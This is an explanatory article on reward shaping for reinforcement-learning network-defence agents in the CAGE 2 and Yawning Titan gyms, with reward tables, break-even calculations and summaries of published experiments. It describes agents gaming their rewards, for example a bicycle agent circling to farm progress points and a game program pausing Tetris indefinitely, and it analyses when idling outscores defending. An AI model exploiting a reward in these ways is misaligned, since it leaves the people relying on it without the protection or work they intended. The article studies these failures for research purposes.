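# Reward shaping for reinforcement-learning security agents: why they learn to idle, and what can be done

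## What is reward shaping, and how are security agents rewarded?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a reward or penalty after each action in the form of a positive or negative number, and gradually changes its behaviour to maximise the total. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards or penalties to the ones that define the task, usually so that the agent learns faster. Researchers train agents this way to defend computer networks and to attack them in simulation. A known risk of reward shaping is that waiting, or some harmless busywork, can score better than doing the job.

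### The learning loop

A bicycle is an easier first example than a network. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a popular account in Danish, describes an agent that learned to balance on a simulated bicycle. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's state: how far it leaned, how that lean was changing, how far the handlebars had turned and how fast they were turning. The agent then chose an action, which was a twist of the handlebars and a shift of the rider's weight. The only reward was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. After a fall, the simulation returned the bicycle to the same starting point. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a reset is the return to a starting state.

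Learning was slow. In one training run, the longest ride in the first 151 episodes covered seven metres. The 40 agents fell about 500 times each, on average, before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds, at which point Randløv stopped the training.

What such an agent acquires is a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each possible action) to every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards weighted down:

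G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Small changes in γ can greatly change the weight of distant rewards. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value at γ = 0.99, but for less than one part in thirty thousand at γ = 0.9, where the agent will in effect ignore it.

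The designer's intent is not part of this loop. Randløv gives the example of an agent controlling a factory machine that must not overheat. The temperature affects the agent's choices only because high temperatures have tended to come before a penalty. If another course of action avoids the penalty equally well, the agent has no reason to prefer the one the designer expected.

### Why designers shape rewards

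A reward that arrives late is hard to learn from. Suppose the bicycle agent steers a little to one side, then to the other, then back, and the bicycle falls. The agent receives one penalty for the whole sequence, with no indication of which turn was at fault.

An agent learns little from a reward it rarely receives. Robohub's *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* gives the example of a robot that must place a ring on a peg. An untrained robot moves more or less at random, which from most starting positions never gets the ring onto the peg. It then receives no reward, so it has no basis for preferring one movement to another.

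The usual remedy is to reward intermediate steps. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, described shaping as adding small rewards along the agent's path to speed up learning, and warned that badly chosen ones can distract the agent from the real objective. The reward that defines the task itself is the base reward, and the base reward plus the additions is the shaped reward. The additions might, for example, reward the robot for each centimetre the ring moves towards the peg, or reward an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. Two kinds of penalty are also common. An action cost applies when the agent takes a particular action, and a time penalty applies at every step or second, whatever the agent does.

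Rewards can also be sparse or dense. The environment gives sparse rewards only in a few defined situations, and dense rewards at nearly every step. Sparse rewards can still be frequent. For example, a reward of +1 for every step on which no machine in the network is compromised is sparse because only one situation triggers it, but a competent defender may receive it most of the time.

Researchers don't use "sparse" and "dense" consistently, even within one group. In 2023, Bates and colleagues called the standard reward of CAGE 2, a popular training environment, sparse because it consists of penalties for unwanted events. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, the same three researchers (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) called it dense because it assigns values to many different network states and also to an action. The later usage is more helpful for examining how an extra reward value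 changes behaviour.

The line between base reward and shaping is also blurrier in security than it is for the ring and the peg. CAGE 2 penalizes the defender for restoring a machine because restoration interrupts the people using it. That interruption harms the network's owner, so one could fairly count the penalty as part of the task. But the penalty's size is also picked by hand, and the agent's choices depend on how it compares with other hand-picked numbers. Bates and colleagues object to dense rewards partly because such rewards set potentially arbitrary exchange rates between the condition of a network and the defender's actions.

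### Defenders and attackers

In a security exercise, the defender is conventionally called the blue agent and the attacker the red agent. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report from research centres at the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University, described the blue agent as doing some of a human defender's work at the speed of a digital attack. Its job is to protect systems, detect malicious activity and react to it. Most earlier uses of AI in this area stopped at detection and left the response to people. The report identified reinforcement learning as the leading approach to automating the response, but found no such system in operational use as of June 2023.

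Agents that learn by trial and error make many mistakes at first, which could disrupt a working network. They therefore train in a cyber gym, a simulated or emulated network where mistakes do no harm. A simulation models the machines in software, while an emulation runs stand-ins for them. The name comes from OpenAI's Gym, a common format for training environments that made it much easier to connect any learning algorithm to any task.

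The attacking agent has a goal it can reach. It may play the adversary in a defender's training, or it may carry out a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses before someone else does. The red actions that Bates and colleagues listed in 2023 form a chain in which the agent scans part of the network for machines, discovers which services a machine runs, exploits one of them to get in, escalates to administrator privileges, and disrupts the target. If the reward comes only with the last step, an untrained agent choosing at random has to get the earlier ones right, in order and on suitable machines, before it learns anything. As with the ring and the peg, this gives designers a reason to reward partial progress.

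The defender's position is different because, as Bates and colleagues point out, no state of the network counts as a victory for it. Success means that nothing bad happens, so the natural base reward is a set of penalties for compromised machines. A quiet step brings the same reward whether the defender's work kept the network quiet or the attacker happened not to move.

This makes it harder to say when a defender is idling. Most cyber gyms include a null action, such as "sleep" or "do nothing", that changes nothing. Taking it is often right, since a defender that keeps restoring healthy machines causes needless disruption. Idling means choosing to do nothing, or something harmless and useless, when acting would serve the task. A table of rewards can often reveal an incentive to idle, but establishing whether a trained agent actually idles requires observing it.

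### Yawning Titan and CAGE 2

Yawning Titan is the more abstract of the two gyms that recur in this research. It represents a network as a graph of linked nodes. Each node has a vulnerability score and is either compromised or not, and the blue agent tries to keep the number of compromised nodes low. Bates and colleagues configured the gym to be deliberately simple. The nodes form a line, and the attacker always enters at the same node. On each step it attacks with probability 90% and otherwise does nothing, and its attacks never fail. The blue agent can scan the network or restore a node and, in an extended version, place a decoy. The experiments used networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes, with episodes of 100 steps.

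The blue agent has no "do nothing" action in that configuration. It can still idle by scanning when a node needs restoring, because a scan leaves every node unchanged.

CAGE 2 more closely resembles a company's network. It is the second in a series of public competitions called the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation, and it runs on CybORG, software that can both simulate and emulate an enterprise network. Its 13 hosts (individual computers) sit in three subnets separated by firewalls. The user subnet has five hosts. The enterprise subnet has three servers and an isolated host for the defender. The operational subnet has three hosts and the Operational Server, which runs a service critical to a manufacturing plant. The attacker begins each episode with a foothold on a user host and must pass through the enterprise subnet to reach the operational subnet, where it tries to disrupt the Operational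 Server for as long as it can.

The blue agent has six kinds of action:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Sleep | None; this is the null action |
| Monitor | Watches for activity |
| Analyse | Examines the processes running on a host |
| Remove | Evicts the attacker from a host, provided it has not yet gained administrator privileges |
| Restore | Returns a host to its initial configuration, interrupting its users |
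| Decoy | Sets up a fake service; an attempt to exploit it fails and exposes the attacker |

These six expand to 145 distinct choices once a target and a type are specified for each. The defender chooses among them using 52 bits of information, four per host. Two of the four show whether the attacker has scanned or exploited the host, and the other two show the attacker's level of access. The information is imperfect, and a valid action sometimes fails. The defender can contain the attacker but never clear the network, because the rules do not allow it to remove the attacker from the original foothold.

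The gym comes with two scripted attackers. B-line has prior knowledge of the layout and takes a nearly optimal, slightly randomised route to the Operational Server. Meander has no such knowledge and explores each subnet thoroughly before moving to the next. The difference matters when reading results, because a defender trained only against B-line has seen only attacks that go almost directly to the server.

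The organisers fixed two bugs in August 2022, after the competition had closed, so scores from before and after the fixes are not strictly comparable. One of the bugs had made an exploit fail on two of the user hosts. MiniCAGE is a later, faster reimplementation that removes bugs but keeps the same network, actions and attacker behaviour. Bates and colleagues used it for their 2026 experiments, with B-line as the attacker.

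They trained their agents with two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more probable. It also limits how much each update can change the policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the return from each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

### Two early cases from outside security

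The bicycle agent's second and better-known task was to ride to a particular place while staying balanced (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). The agent had to learn both skills at once, and at first it kept falling off far from the goal, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly.

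Riding in circles can earn an agent more than reaching the goal. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for every metre it gets farther away. A direct ride to a goal 100 metres off earns 100 points. A loop that brings the bicycle 20 metres closer and then takes it 20 metres back earns 20 points per lap, so after six laps the circling agent has earned more than the direct ride would (ignoring discounting and any bonus for arriving). If the agent also lost a point for every metre it moved away, each lap would add up to zero. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lack the potential-based form, in which gains and losses offset one another in roughly this way.

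The other case involves actual inactivity. Murphy (2013) wrote a program to play Nintendo games and described it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, published at a tongue-in-cheek computer science conference with a note that the work was real. The program examines a short recording of a person playing, finds locations in the console's memory whose values tend to go up, and treats increases in those values as winning. It then searches for sequences of button presses that increase them, without using reinforcement learning.

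The program played Tetris very badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, which Murphy thinks probably registered as progress, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. Since the program learned no policy from rewards, the case is evidence about what an objective can favour, not about what a trained agent will do. It is also debatable whether this was idling, because the program probably had no good move left by then.

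The same program paused in Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles. Murphy guesses that pausing still counted as modest progress because values such as the position in the music kept advancing. On its last life, the program stayed paused for about a thousand frames, some 17 seconds, until its search found a promising sequence of moves. Then it unpaused and quickly killed three monsters.

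## When does doing nothing earn more than defending?

A reward table can make idling the best policy. A simple calculation comparing the return from waiting with the return from acting is often enough to tell whether it does. The calculations below are illustrations that apply published reward values to simplified situations. They do not report what any trained agent did.

*Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) gives a good reason to penalise a defender for acting. A defender whose only goal was to keep the attacker out could maximise its reward by shutting off access to the whole system at once, which would also lock out ordinary users. But if the penalty is too high, the defender loses more points by defending than by letting the attack proceed.

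### Yawning Titan: a reward for waiting

In 2026, Bates and colleagues published part of the reward table from Yawning Titan's repository, alongside a simplified version they used to train agents.

| Action or state | Yawning Titan | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Scan the network | 0 | 0 |
| Reduce a node's vulnerability | −0.5 | not included |
| Restore a node | −1 | −0.5 |
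| Place a decoy | not included | −0.25 |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 | not included |
| Isolate a node | −10 | not included |
| Compromised nodes | −1 each, but only when they exceed 30% of the network | −1 each |
| Lower vulnerability | +4 × the reduction | not included |

In a network of ten nodes, three compromised nodes make up exactly 30%, so they incur no penalty. Waiting then scores 0.5 per step and restoring scores −1, so waiting is better by 1.5 points. When a fourth node falls, the penalty applies to all four. Waiting now scores 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, while restoring one node brings the count back to three and scores −1. On these figures the agent should wait until the fourth node falls, restore one, and go back to waiting. If it has to choose an action before it sees the attacker's next move, it does better over a long episode to restore at three, before the penalty begins, but neither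 plan ever fully cleans the network.

The total saving is smaller than the 1.5 points per step might suggest. If the attacker compromises new nodes at a constant rate, a defender that keeps the number of compromised nodes at three must restore nodes as often as one that keeps it at zero. It skips only the first three restores, which saves 4.5 points over the whole episode. In a 50-node network, the free allowance is 15 nodes, so the saving is 22.5 points.

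Faster spread can cancel that saving. Suppose three compromised nodes give the attacker more routes, so the defender must restore on 20% of steps instead of 10%. The extra restores reduce the reward by 0.15 points per step, which cancels the 4.5-point saving after 30 steps. The threshold therefore favours idling most clearly when the attacker is slow or gains little from extra compromised nodes.

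The table omits parts of the reward function that also matter. *Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023) lists the same penalties as the table for restoring and isolating, and a reward of 0.5 for doing nothing. It also describes points for removing the attacker from a node, a penalty for doing nothing when many nodes are infected, and a possible penalty for restoring a safe node. If removing the attacker earns more than 1.5 points, restoring a compromised node earns more than waiting in the same step. Reducing a node's vulnerability, which is in the table, loses 0.5 points but earns four times the reduction, so it beats waiting whenever it lowers the vulnerability score by more than 0.25.

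Bates and colleagues say the repository offers no clear justification for the magnitudes in the original table. Their simplified version removes both features that favour waiting, since it gives a penalty of 0.1 for doing nothing and a penalty of 1 for every compromised node from the start. The agents they trained on it therefore can't show how an agent would respond to the bonus or the 30% threshold.

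Other researchers have used the same gym with rewards that contain no such incentive. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024), the reward at each step is the share of nodes that the attacker has not compromised. One compromised node in ten lowers the reward by 0.1 per step, and restoring it carries no penalty. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) removes the null action from Yawning Titan. Actions carry no penalty in that version, so upgrading a node is always better than doing nothing.

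### CAGE 2: when does a restore pay for itself?

CAGE 2 has no bonus for waiting. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the blue agent's reward at each step as

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − b − 10m

Here h and s are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers on which the attacker has administrator access. The term b is 1 if the blue agent restores a machine on that step, m is 1 if the attacker disrupts the Operational Server, and each is 0 otherwise. The formula subtracts 1 from h so that the blue agent is not penalized for the attacker's permanent foothold.

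The highest possible score is zero. To achieve it, the defender must keep the attacker from gaining administrator access anywhere else and must never restore a machine. Sometimes the defender can achieve this by doing nothing for the whole episode. For example, Kiely and colleagues included a baseline attacker that takes no offensive actions, to test whether a defender can recognise that there is no threat.

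Restore is the only blue action that the reward formula penalises. Monitoring, analysing, placing decoys and removing the attacker carry no more penalty than sleeping. The formula also gives no penalty for a compromised machine until the attacker gains administrator access, so a quick defender can often remove the attacker without losing a point. Occasionally, an exploit yields administrator access at once, leaving no time to do this. The incentive to idle arises once the attacker has administrator access, when only a restore will work.

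Suppose the attacker has administrator access to one user host, will not spread from it, and will not retake it after a restore. Restoring the host costs 1 now and saves 0.1 on every remaining step, starting with the current one. With n steps left, the net gain is

0.1 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) − 1

| Steps left | No discounting | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.51 | −0.59 |
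| 10 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.35 |
| 11 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.31 |
| 30 | +2.00 | +1.60 | −0.04 |
| 100 | +9.00 | +5.34 | just below 0 |

Without discounting, the restore breaks even after ten steps, and at γ = 0.99 it takes eleven. At γ = 0.9 it never breaks even, because even an endless run of 0.1-point savings has a discounted total of only 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is the restore's penalty. In general, an action with penalty c that saves s per step can break even only if s/(1 − γ) is greater than c. Restoring a server easily meets this condition. It also has a penalty of 1 but saves 1 per step, so it breaks even in the step when the restore happens.

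Bates and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in both their studies, so the last column does not describe their agents. But Acuto and colleagues trained some of their Yawning Titan agents at γ = 0.75, where a penalty ten steps away counts for about 6% of its full value.

If the attacker can come back, restoring looks worse. An attacker that already knows which services the host runs may need only two more actions, an exploit and an escalation, to regain administrator access. A restore that keeps the attacker out for two steps avoids 0.2 points in penalties but incurs a 1-point penalty. The defender can do better by restoring once and then using the removal action, which carries no penalty, each time the attacker returns, provided it detects the attacker in time.

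### What the end of the episode does

An infection late in an episode has little time to reduce the defender's score. On the assumptions above, restoring a user host with fewer than ten steps left loses more points than leaving it infected, at any discount factor. The CAGE 2 organisers tested defenders on episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, so the last nine steps make up 30% of the shortest episode and 9% of the longest. A real network has no final step, and its owner would still have an infected machine after the scoring stopped.

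The agent's observations don't include the current time step, so it can't learn to restore infected hosts early in an episode and ignore them near the end. If infections are equally likely at every step of a 100-step episode, the agent is penalized for an unrestored user host for 50.5 steps on average, and restoring it gains about 4 points without discounting. In a 30-step episode, the average is 15.5 steps and the gain is only 0.55 points. Short training episodes can therefore make restoring seem barely worthwhile throughout the episode.

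Longer episodes have the opposite effect, strengthening the case for waiting, if the reward function penalises a loss once but a defence repeatedly. *Training Automated Defense Strategies* uses such a reward, with one penalty when the attacker captures a flag, which marks a target, and a penalty on every step for each defence the defender has switched on. With invented penalties of 50 points for the flag and 1 point per step for the defence, a defender that switched the defence on with 100 steps left would lose 100 points to save at most 50. It would do better to wait until the attacker was close to the flag, or until fewer than 50 steps remained.

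A large reward for surviving to the end does little to offset this in a long episode. Acuto and colleagues gave their agents 100 points for lasting 500 steps and took away 100 if the attacker captured more than 80% of the network. Both amounts are 0 by default in *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards*, documentation from Dstl, the British defence laboratory behind the gym. At γ = 0.99, 100 points at the end of 500 steps are worth about 0.7 at the start, only slightly more than the 0.5 for waiting one step. The penalty for losing has more influence because it can arrive much sooner.

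### The risk of spread

The break-even table leaves out the main reason to restore a user host, which is to stop the attacker from using it to reach more valuable machines. B-line, the attacker with prior knowledge of the network, goes from a user host to an enterprise host, then a second enterprise host, then the Operational Server, according to a description of the gym's code on Ecosyste.ms. If each machine takes three successful actions (discovering its services, exploiting one and escalating), the first disruption can come on the tenth action.

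A penalty of 10 that lies ten steps ahead counts as 9.0 points at γ = 0.99 and as 3.5 points at γ = 0.9. Even ignoring every other penalty, a restore is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one such disruption by about 11 percentage points at γ = 0.99, or about 29 at γ = 0.9. If the attacker would disrupt the server for five steps in a row, a reduction of about 2 percentage points is enough at γ = 0.99. These requirements are modest, so counting later disruption can easily reverse the conclusion that a user host isn't worth restoring.

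However, leaving the user host alone and restoring the enterprise server once the attacker gets there can look better for the defender. That restore has the same 1-point penalty but avoids ten times as much loss per step. Bates and colleagues argue that the standard reward biases agents towards restoring servers and neglecting user hosts, even though the attacker has to pass through a user host to reach the Operational Server. The formula also deducts 0.1 for a compromised host in the operational subnet, the same as for a user host, although the operational host is much closer to the target.

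In principle, an agent can learn that an infected user host now tends to mean a 10-point penalty later, even if the reward table has no explicit penalty for this risk. But it has to discover that link by trial and error, and it may stop restoring hosts before it does.

### How an agent learns to idle when acting would pay

Idling is optimal when waiting earns the highest return, while learned idling is when the agent has settled on waiting even though another policy would earn more.

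Suppose one of 13 hosts is infected, and restoring it avoids a loss of 5 points, the penalty for leaving a user host infected for 50 steps. Each restore carries a penalty of 1 point, so restoring the infected host nets 4 points and restoring any of the other twelve loses 1. An agent that picks a host at random averages (4 − 12)/13, a loss of about 0.6 points per restore. Sleeping carries no penalty of its own. The best policy restores the infected host, but an agent that can't yet tell which host is infected does better by never restoring.

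The infected host differs from one occasion to the next, so "Restore host 7" is right on only one occasion in 13. The agent could identify the infected host from its observations, but at the start of training its neural network has not learned to use them. The same action therefore produces far more bad results than good ones, and the bad ones dominate the early updates.

PPO and related methods turn those results into a change of policy by means of the advantage. This is the return from an action minus the average return the current policy obtains from the same state:

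A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the policy-gradient update, which Bates and colleagues set out in their 2023 study, the sign of the advantage decides whether an action becomes more or less probable. In the usual design, where the neural network assigns each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities, the average push on an action's score is its probability multiplied by its advantage:

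push on the score of a = π(a | s) × A(s, a)

The multiplication by π(a | s) makes the habit of idling hard to reverse. CAGE 2 has 145 choices, so each starts with a probability of about 1/145. If the right restore has an advantage of 4, the push towards it is about 0.03. If early losses then cut the probability of every restore to one in 10,000, the push falls to 0.0004, even though the right restore is still worth 4 points more than the alternative. The agent also tries the right restore far less often. At first it does so about once in 145 steps, or roughly once in one and a half episodes of 100 steps, but later only about once in 100 episodes.

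PPO contains two safeguards, but neither is sure to prevent this. It limits the size of each update, which slows the decline but doesn't change its direction. Many versions also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. Bates and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01 in 2023. Even with 145 equally likely choices, that bonus adds only about 0.05 to the quantity PPO maximises.

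A DQN gets stuck in a different way. It explores by choosing actions at random on a share of steps, which in the 2026 experiments fell from 100% at the start of training to 0.5%. At 0.5%, an agent that has come to undervalue restoring will try the right restore by chance about once in 29,000 steps, or 290 episodes. The algorithm partly compensates by storing past experience and learning from it again. In those experiments the store held 200,000 steps, so an early success could keep influencing its estimates of each action's value until newer experience replaced it.

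Neglect can also correct itself, because a defender that stops restoring hosts may soon face a network in which even random restores gain points on average. If the attacker holds three hosts instead of one, and restoring any of them gains 5 points, a random restore gains about 0.15 on average. This correction works better against Meander than against B-line, which compromises few hosts on its way to the server.

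One way to test whether idling earns the most reward is to write a simple defender by hand, such as one that restores any host where the attacker has administrator access, and score it with the same reward. If it outscores the idling agent, the agent has failed to learn something the reward favours, and better exploration may help. If no alternative scores higher, the reward is probably at fault, and more training will only make the agent idle more reliably.

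### Penalties that disappear as the defence improves

An agent can stop improving even when its actions carry no penalty. One reward that Bates and colleagues tested in 2026 gives −1 when the attacker has compromised every node in the network and 0 otherwise. In a ten-node network, a defender that loses nine nodes receives the same reward as a defender that loses none.

This reward gives a useful training signal early on, because an untrained defender often loses the whole network and is penalised. Once the agent can reliably save a single node, every course of action it tries has a return of 0. The average return is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy-gradient update provides no learning signal. Training then doesn't favour restoring over scanning until the agent's defence gets worse and it is penalised again.

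The learning signal from penalties weakens well before it vanishes. Bates and colleagues (2023) trained their agents on batches of 20,000 steps, or 200 episodes of 100 steps each. If the whole network falls in half of all episodes, 100 episodes in a batch contain a penalty. If it falls in 1% of them, only two do, and the agent has to work out from those two what it should have done differently.

For this reason, Bates and colleagues warn designers against sparse rewards that depend on a bad outcome. The warning applies most strongly to a penalty that stops before the job is done. A reward of −1 for every step with at least one compromised node also consists only of penalties, and these too become rarer as the defender improves. But they disappear only when the network is clean and there is nothing left to learn. In the 2026 experiments, agents trained on that reward did about as well in most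 settings as agents that received +1 for a clean network.

Fading penalties are more dangerous when combined with an action cost. In the 13-host example, let f be the share of steps on which a host is infected. Restoring a random host then earns an average of 5f/13 − 1 points. That is a loss of about 0.6 if a host is always infected, and about 0.96 if decoys and early removals have cut f to 10%. The agent's success with other actions has made restoring look worse, although restoring the right host is worth as much as before. When the attacker does break through, the agent may have almost stopped using the one action that could remove it.

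## What do trained defenders actually do under shaped rewards?

Published experiments contain little direct evidence that trained defenders idle. Where researchers counted actions, the defenders usually acted on nearly every step, sometimes far more often than the network needed. Agents trained on the same reward also behaved very differently, so it is hard to predict what an agent will do from its reward table alone.

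### Resizing the penalties

In 2023, Bates and colleagues tested whether different rewards would help CAGE 2 defenders learn faster or better. Their baseline was the winning competition entry, a PPO agent with a fixed rule for choosing decoys, which they retrained after the organisers fixed the gym's bugs. They trained each version from scratch 15 times, for 75,000 episodes per run. They scored every agent with the original reward, regardless of which reward it had trained on.

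Three versions resized the penalties. One did so unevenly, leaving the 0.1-point penalty unchanged but multiplying the 1-point and 10-point penalties by ten. Two more versions replaced every reward of 0 with a small bonus. The last version added a curiosity bonus for reaching states that the agent's model had predicted badly.

| Training reward | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
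| Original | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Uneven increase | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for a penalty-free step | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| Bonus of 1 for a penalty-free step | −15.8 | −17.2 |
| Curiosity | −18.1 | −19.0 |

(Scores are averages over 100-step episodes.)

Resizing the penalties made no significant difference to the final score against B-line, but two of the three versions did far worse against Meander, probably for different reasons. Dividing every penalty by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, so those agents failed to learn behaviour that would still have earned a higher reward. The uneven version changes the trade-offs. If the restore penalty rose to 10 along with the other 1-point penalties, restoring a user host would take 100 steps instead of ten to avoid as much in penalties as it incurred.

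The scores are consistent with the failing agents having abandoned the user hosts, but don't establish it. Between the 50-step and 100-step results, both groups of failing agents lost about 0.5 points per extra step, compared with 0.16 for the baseline. Leaving all four user hosts other than the foothold to the attacker would lose 0.4 points per step. But restoring a machine on every second step would lose 0.5, and the study contains no action counts that could show whether the agents neglected hosts or restored them too often.

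The bonuses made little difference. Bates and colleagues concluded that the bonuses had not led agents to game the reward, for example by avoiding scans of machines that might be compromised. This conclusion, too, is based on scores rather than action counts. Avoiding scans would have been a poor strategy, because the gym calculates the reward from the true state of the network, not from what the defender has noticed. A bonus for a quiet network also differs from a bonus for sleeping, because a defender that cleans the network with a restore receives the bonus on every later quiet step.

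Curiosity lowered the average score and made results more variable, although it had helped agents in CAGE 1 and in the unpatched version of CAGE 2. Bates and colleagues suggest that the bug fixes and the decoy rule left little for a curious agent to discover.

### Compromises that the reward misses

Within each step, a gym processes the attacker's move and the defender's move one after the other, and then calculates the reward. If the attacker compromises a node and the defender restores it before the step ends, the reward for the state of the network is the same as if no attack had happened. For their 2026 experiments, Bates and colleagues devised a ground truth score that includes these brief compromises:

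Score(t) = max(m_intra, m_end)

Here m_intra is the number of compromised nodes partway through step t, and m_end is the number at the end. If the attacker holds three nodes during the step and the defender then restores one, the score is 3. Lower scores are better, and the scores below are per-step averages.

The score makes it possible to compare agents trained on different rewards, but it still involves value judgements. It counts every machine equally, so an infected office PC adds as much as an infected Operational Server, and it ignores the disruption caused by restoring machines. It also needs information that is available only in a simulator, so a defender on a real network could not use it.

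Alongside the average score, Bates and colleagues report the average in the worst 5% of cases, known as conditional value at risk. They also measure how much an agent's reward fluctuates during a training run and how much the final results of separate runs differ. The last measure is hard to interpret because its formula first divides each result by a standard deviation. If that is the standard deviation of the same runs, tightly grouped runs and widely scattered ones can receive the same value. Counting how many runs reached the best possible score is more informative.

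### Five rewards in Yawning Titan

The 2026 study compared five rewards:

| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the Operational Server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
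| Dense | −1 per compromised node | Not tested |
| Dense with action costs | −1 per compromised node, plus penalties for restores and decoys | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network size and turn order, and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. The attacker moved first, the defender moved first, or the order varied so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. These are the results for agents that could place decoys:

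| Reward | PPO, all networks | PPO, worst 5% | PPO, 50 nodes | DQN, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 6.58 | 1.12 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 9.75 | 1.48 |
| Dense with action costs | 6.21 | 6.52 | 16.06 | 5.44 |
| Dense | 6.29 | 6.60 | 17.78 | 3.80 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 26.76 | 5.98 |

The sparse positive-negative reward had the best average, but its 95% confidence interval (1.38 to 2.63) overlapped that of the sparse positive reward (2.02 to 3.36). Both clearly outperformed the dense rewards. The sparse negative reward did worst, as expected, because its penalty disappears once the defender can save a single node.

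Action costs don't explain why the dense rewards did badly. With PPO, the average was almost the same with and without action costs. With DQN, the average was worse with action costs, but only because of the 50-node network. In networks of 5, 10 and 20 nodes, the agents with action costs did slightly better.

The plain dense reward favours the best policy, so a bad incentive doesn't explain why agents trained with it fail to learn that policy either. When the attacker moves first, the defender can't prevent an attack on the entry node, only undo it. The best policy is to restore that node on every step, which gives a score of 0.9 because the attacker strikes on 90% of steps. The sparse positive reward also favours this policy. In the 50-node network, all 25 sparse positive agents learned it, but none of the 25 dense agents did.

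The published breakdown by network size lists an average of 8.73 compromised nodes for the reward with action costs in a five-node network, which is impossible. The overall average of 6.21 implies a value of about 1.65, so the mistake is probably confined to the breakdowns. Even if 8.73 were included, the overall average would be 7.63 and the ranking would be almost the same.

The averages also don't show how unreliable the better rewards became in the hardest setting. With 50 nodes and a varying turn order, agents trained with the sparse positive reward had an average of 27 compromised nodes, more than half the network. The best of the 25 runs scored 0.94, so a nearly perfect policy was possible, but most runs didn't find it.

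Sparse rewards did not do best in every setting either. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) had already reported an exception in *Less is more?*, which tested three of these rewards. With ten nodes, no decoys and the defender moving first, dense agents averaged 1.76 compromised nodes and sparse positive agents 3.91. In that setting, the network is clean at the end of a step only if the attacker does nothing, which happens 10% of the time, so the sparse positive agent rarely receives its reward. The 2026 tables repeat many of the 2025 figures, so the two papers are not independent confirmation of each other.

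The 2026 paper states that the best DQN agents, like the best PPO agents, always came from one of the two rewards for a clean network. Its averages don't fully support this. When the defender moved first, DQN agents trained with the dense reward averaged 0.77, compared with 1.25 for sparse positive-negative and 2.12 for sparse positive (lower is better).

### How often did the agents act?

With the attacker moving first, the agents used their 100 steps as follows, averaged across network sizes:

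| Reward | Scan | Restore | Place a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Dense | 0 | 88.4 | 11.6 |
| Dense with action costs | 0 | 81.3 | 18.7 |
| Sparse negative | 0.4 | 67.6 | 32.0 |

This is the opposite of idling. The attacker does nothing on about 10 of the 100 steps, so roughly ten of the sparse agents' restores were unnecessary. Neither their reward nor the ground truth score penalized these. On a real network, a defender that reset a machine at every opportunity would be a serious nuisance.

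In this version of the gym, an idle agent would scan. Agents trained with penalties for acting could have avoided all of those penalties by only scanning, but they averaged at most 1.34 scans per episode in any of the three turn orders. The highest average under any reward was 12.24, from agents trained with the sparse negative reward that moved before the attacker.

Acting often didn't make a defender effective. The sparse negative agents in the table above restored a node or placed a decoy on more than 99% of steps, and the attacker still held an average of 9.31 nodes. The published counts don't include which nodes the agents chose, so readers can't tell useful restores from badly aimed ones.

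### Do positive numbers matter?

The three weakest rewards consist only of penalties, so perhaps agents learn better from positive rewards. Bates and colleagues tested this in the ten-node network. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. They also made the dense reward positive by giving +1 for each uncompromised node.

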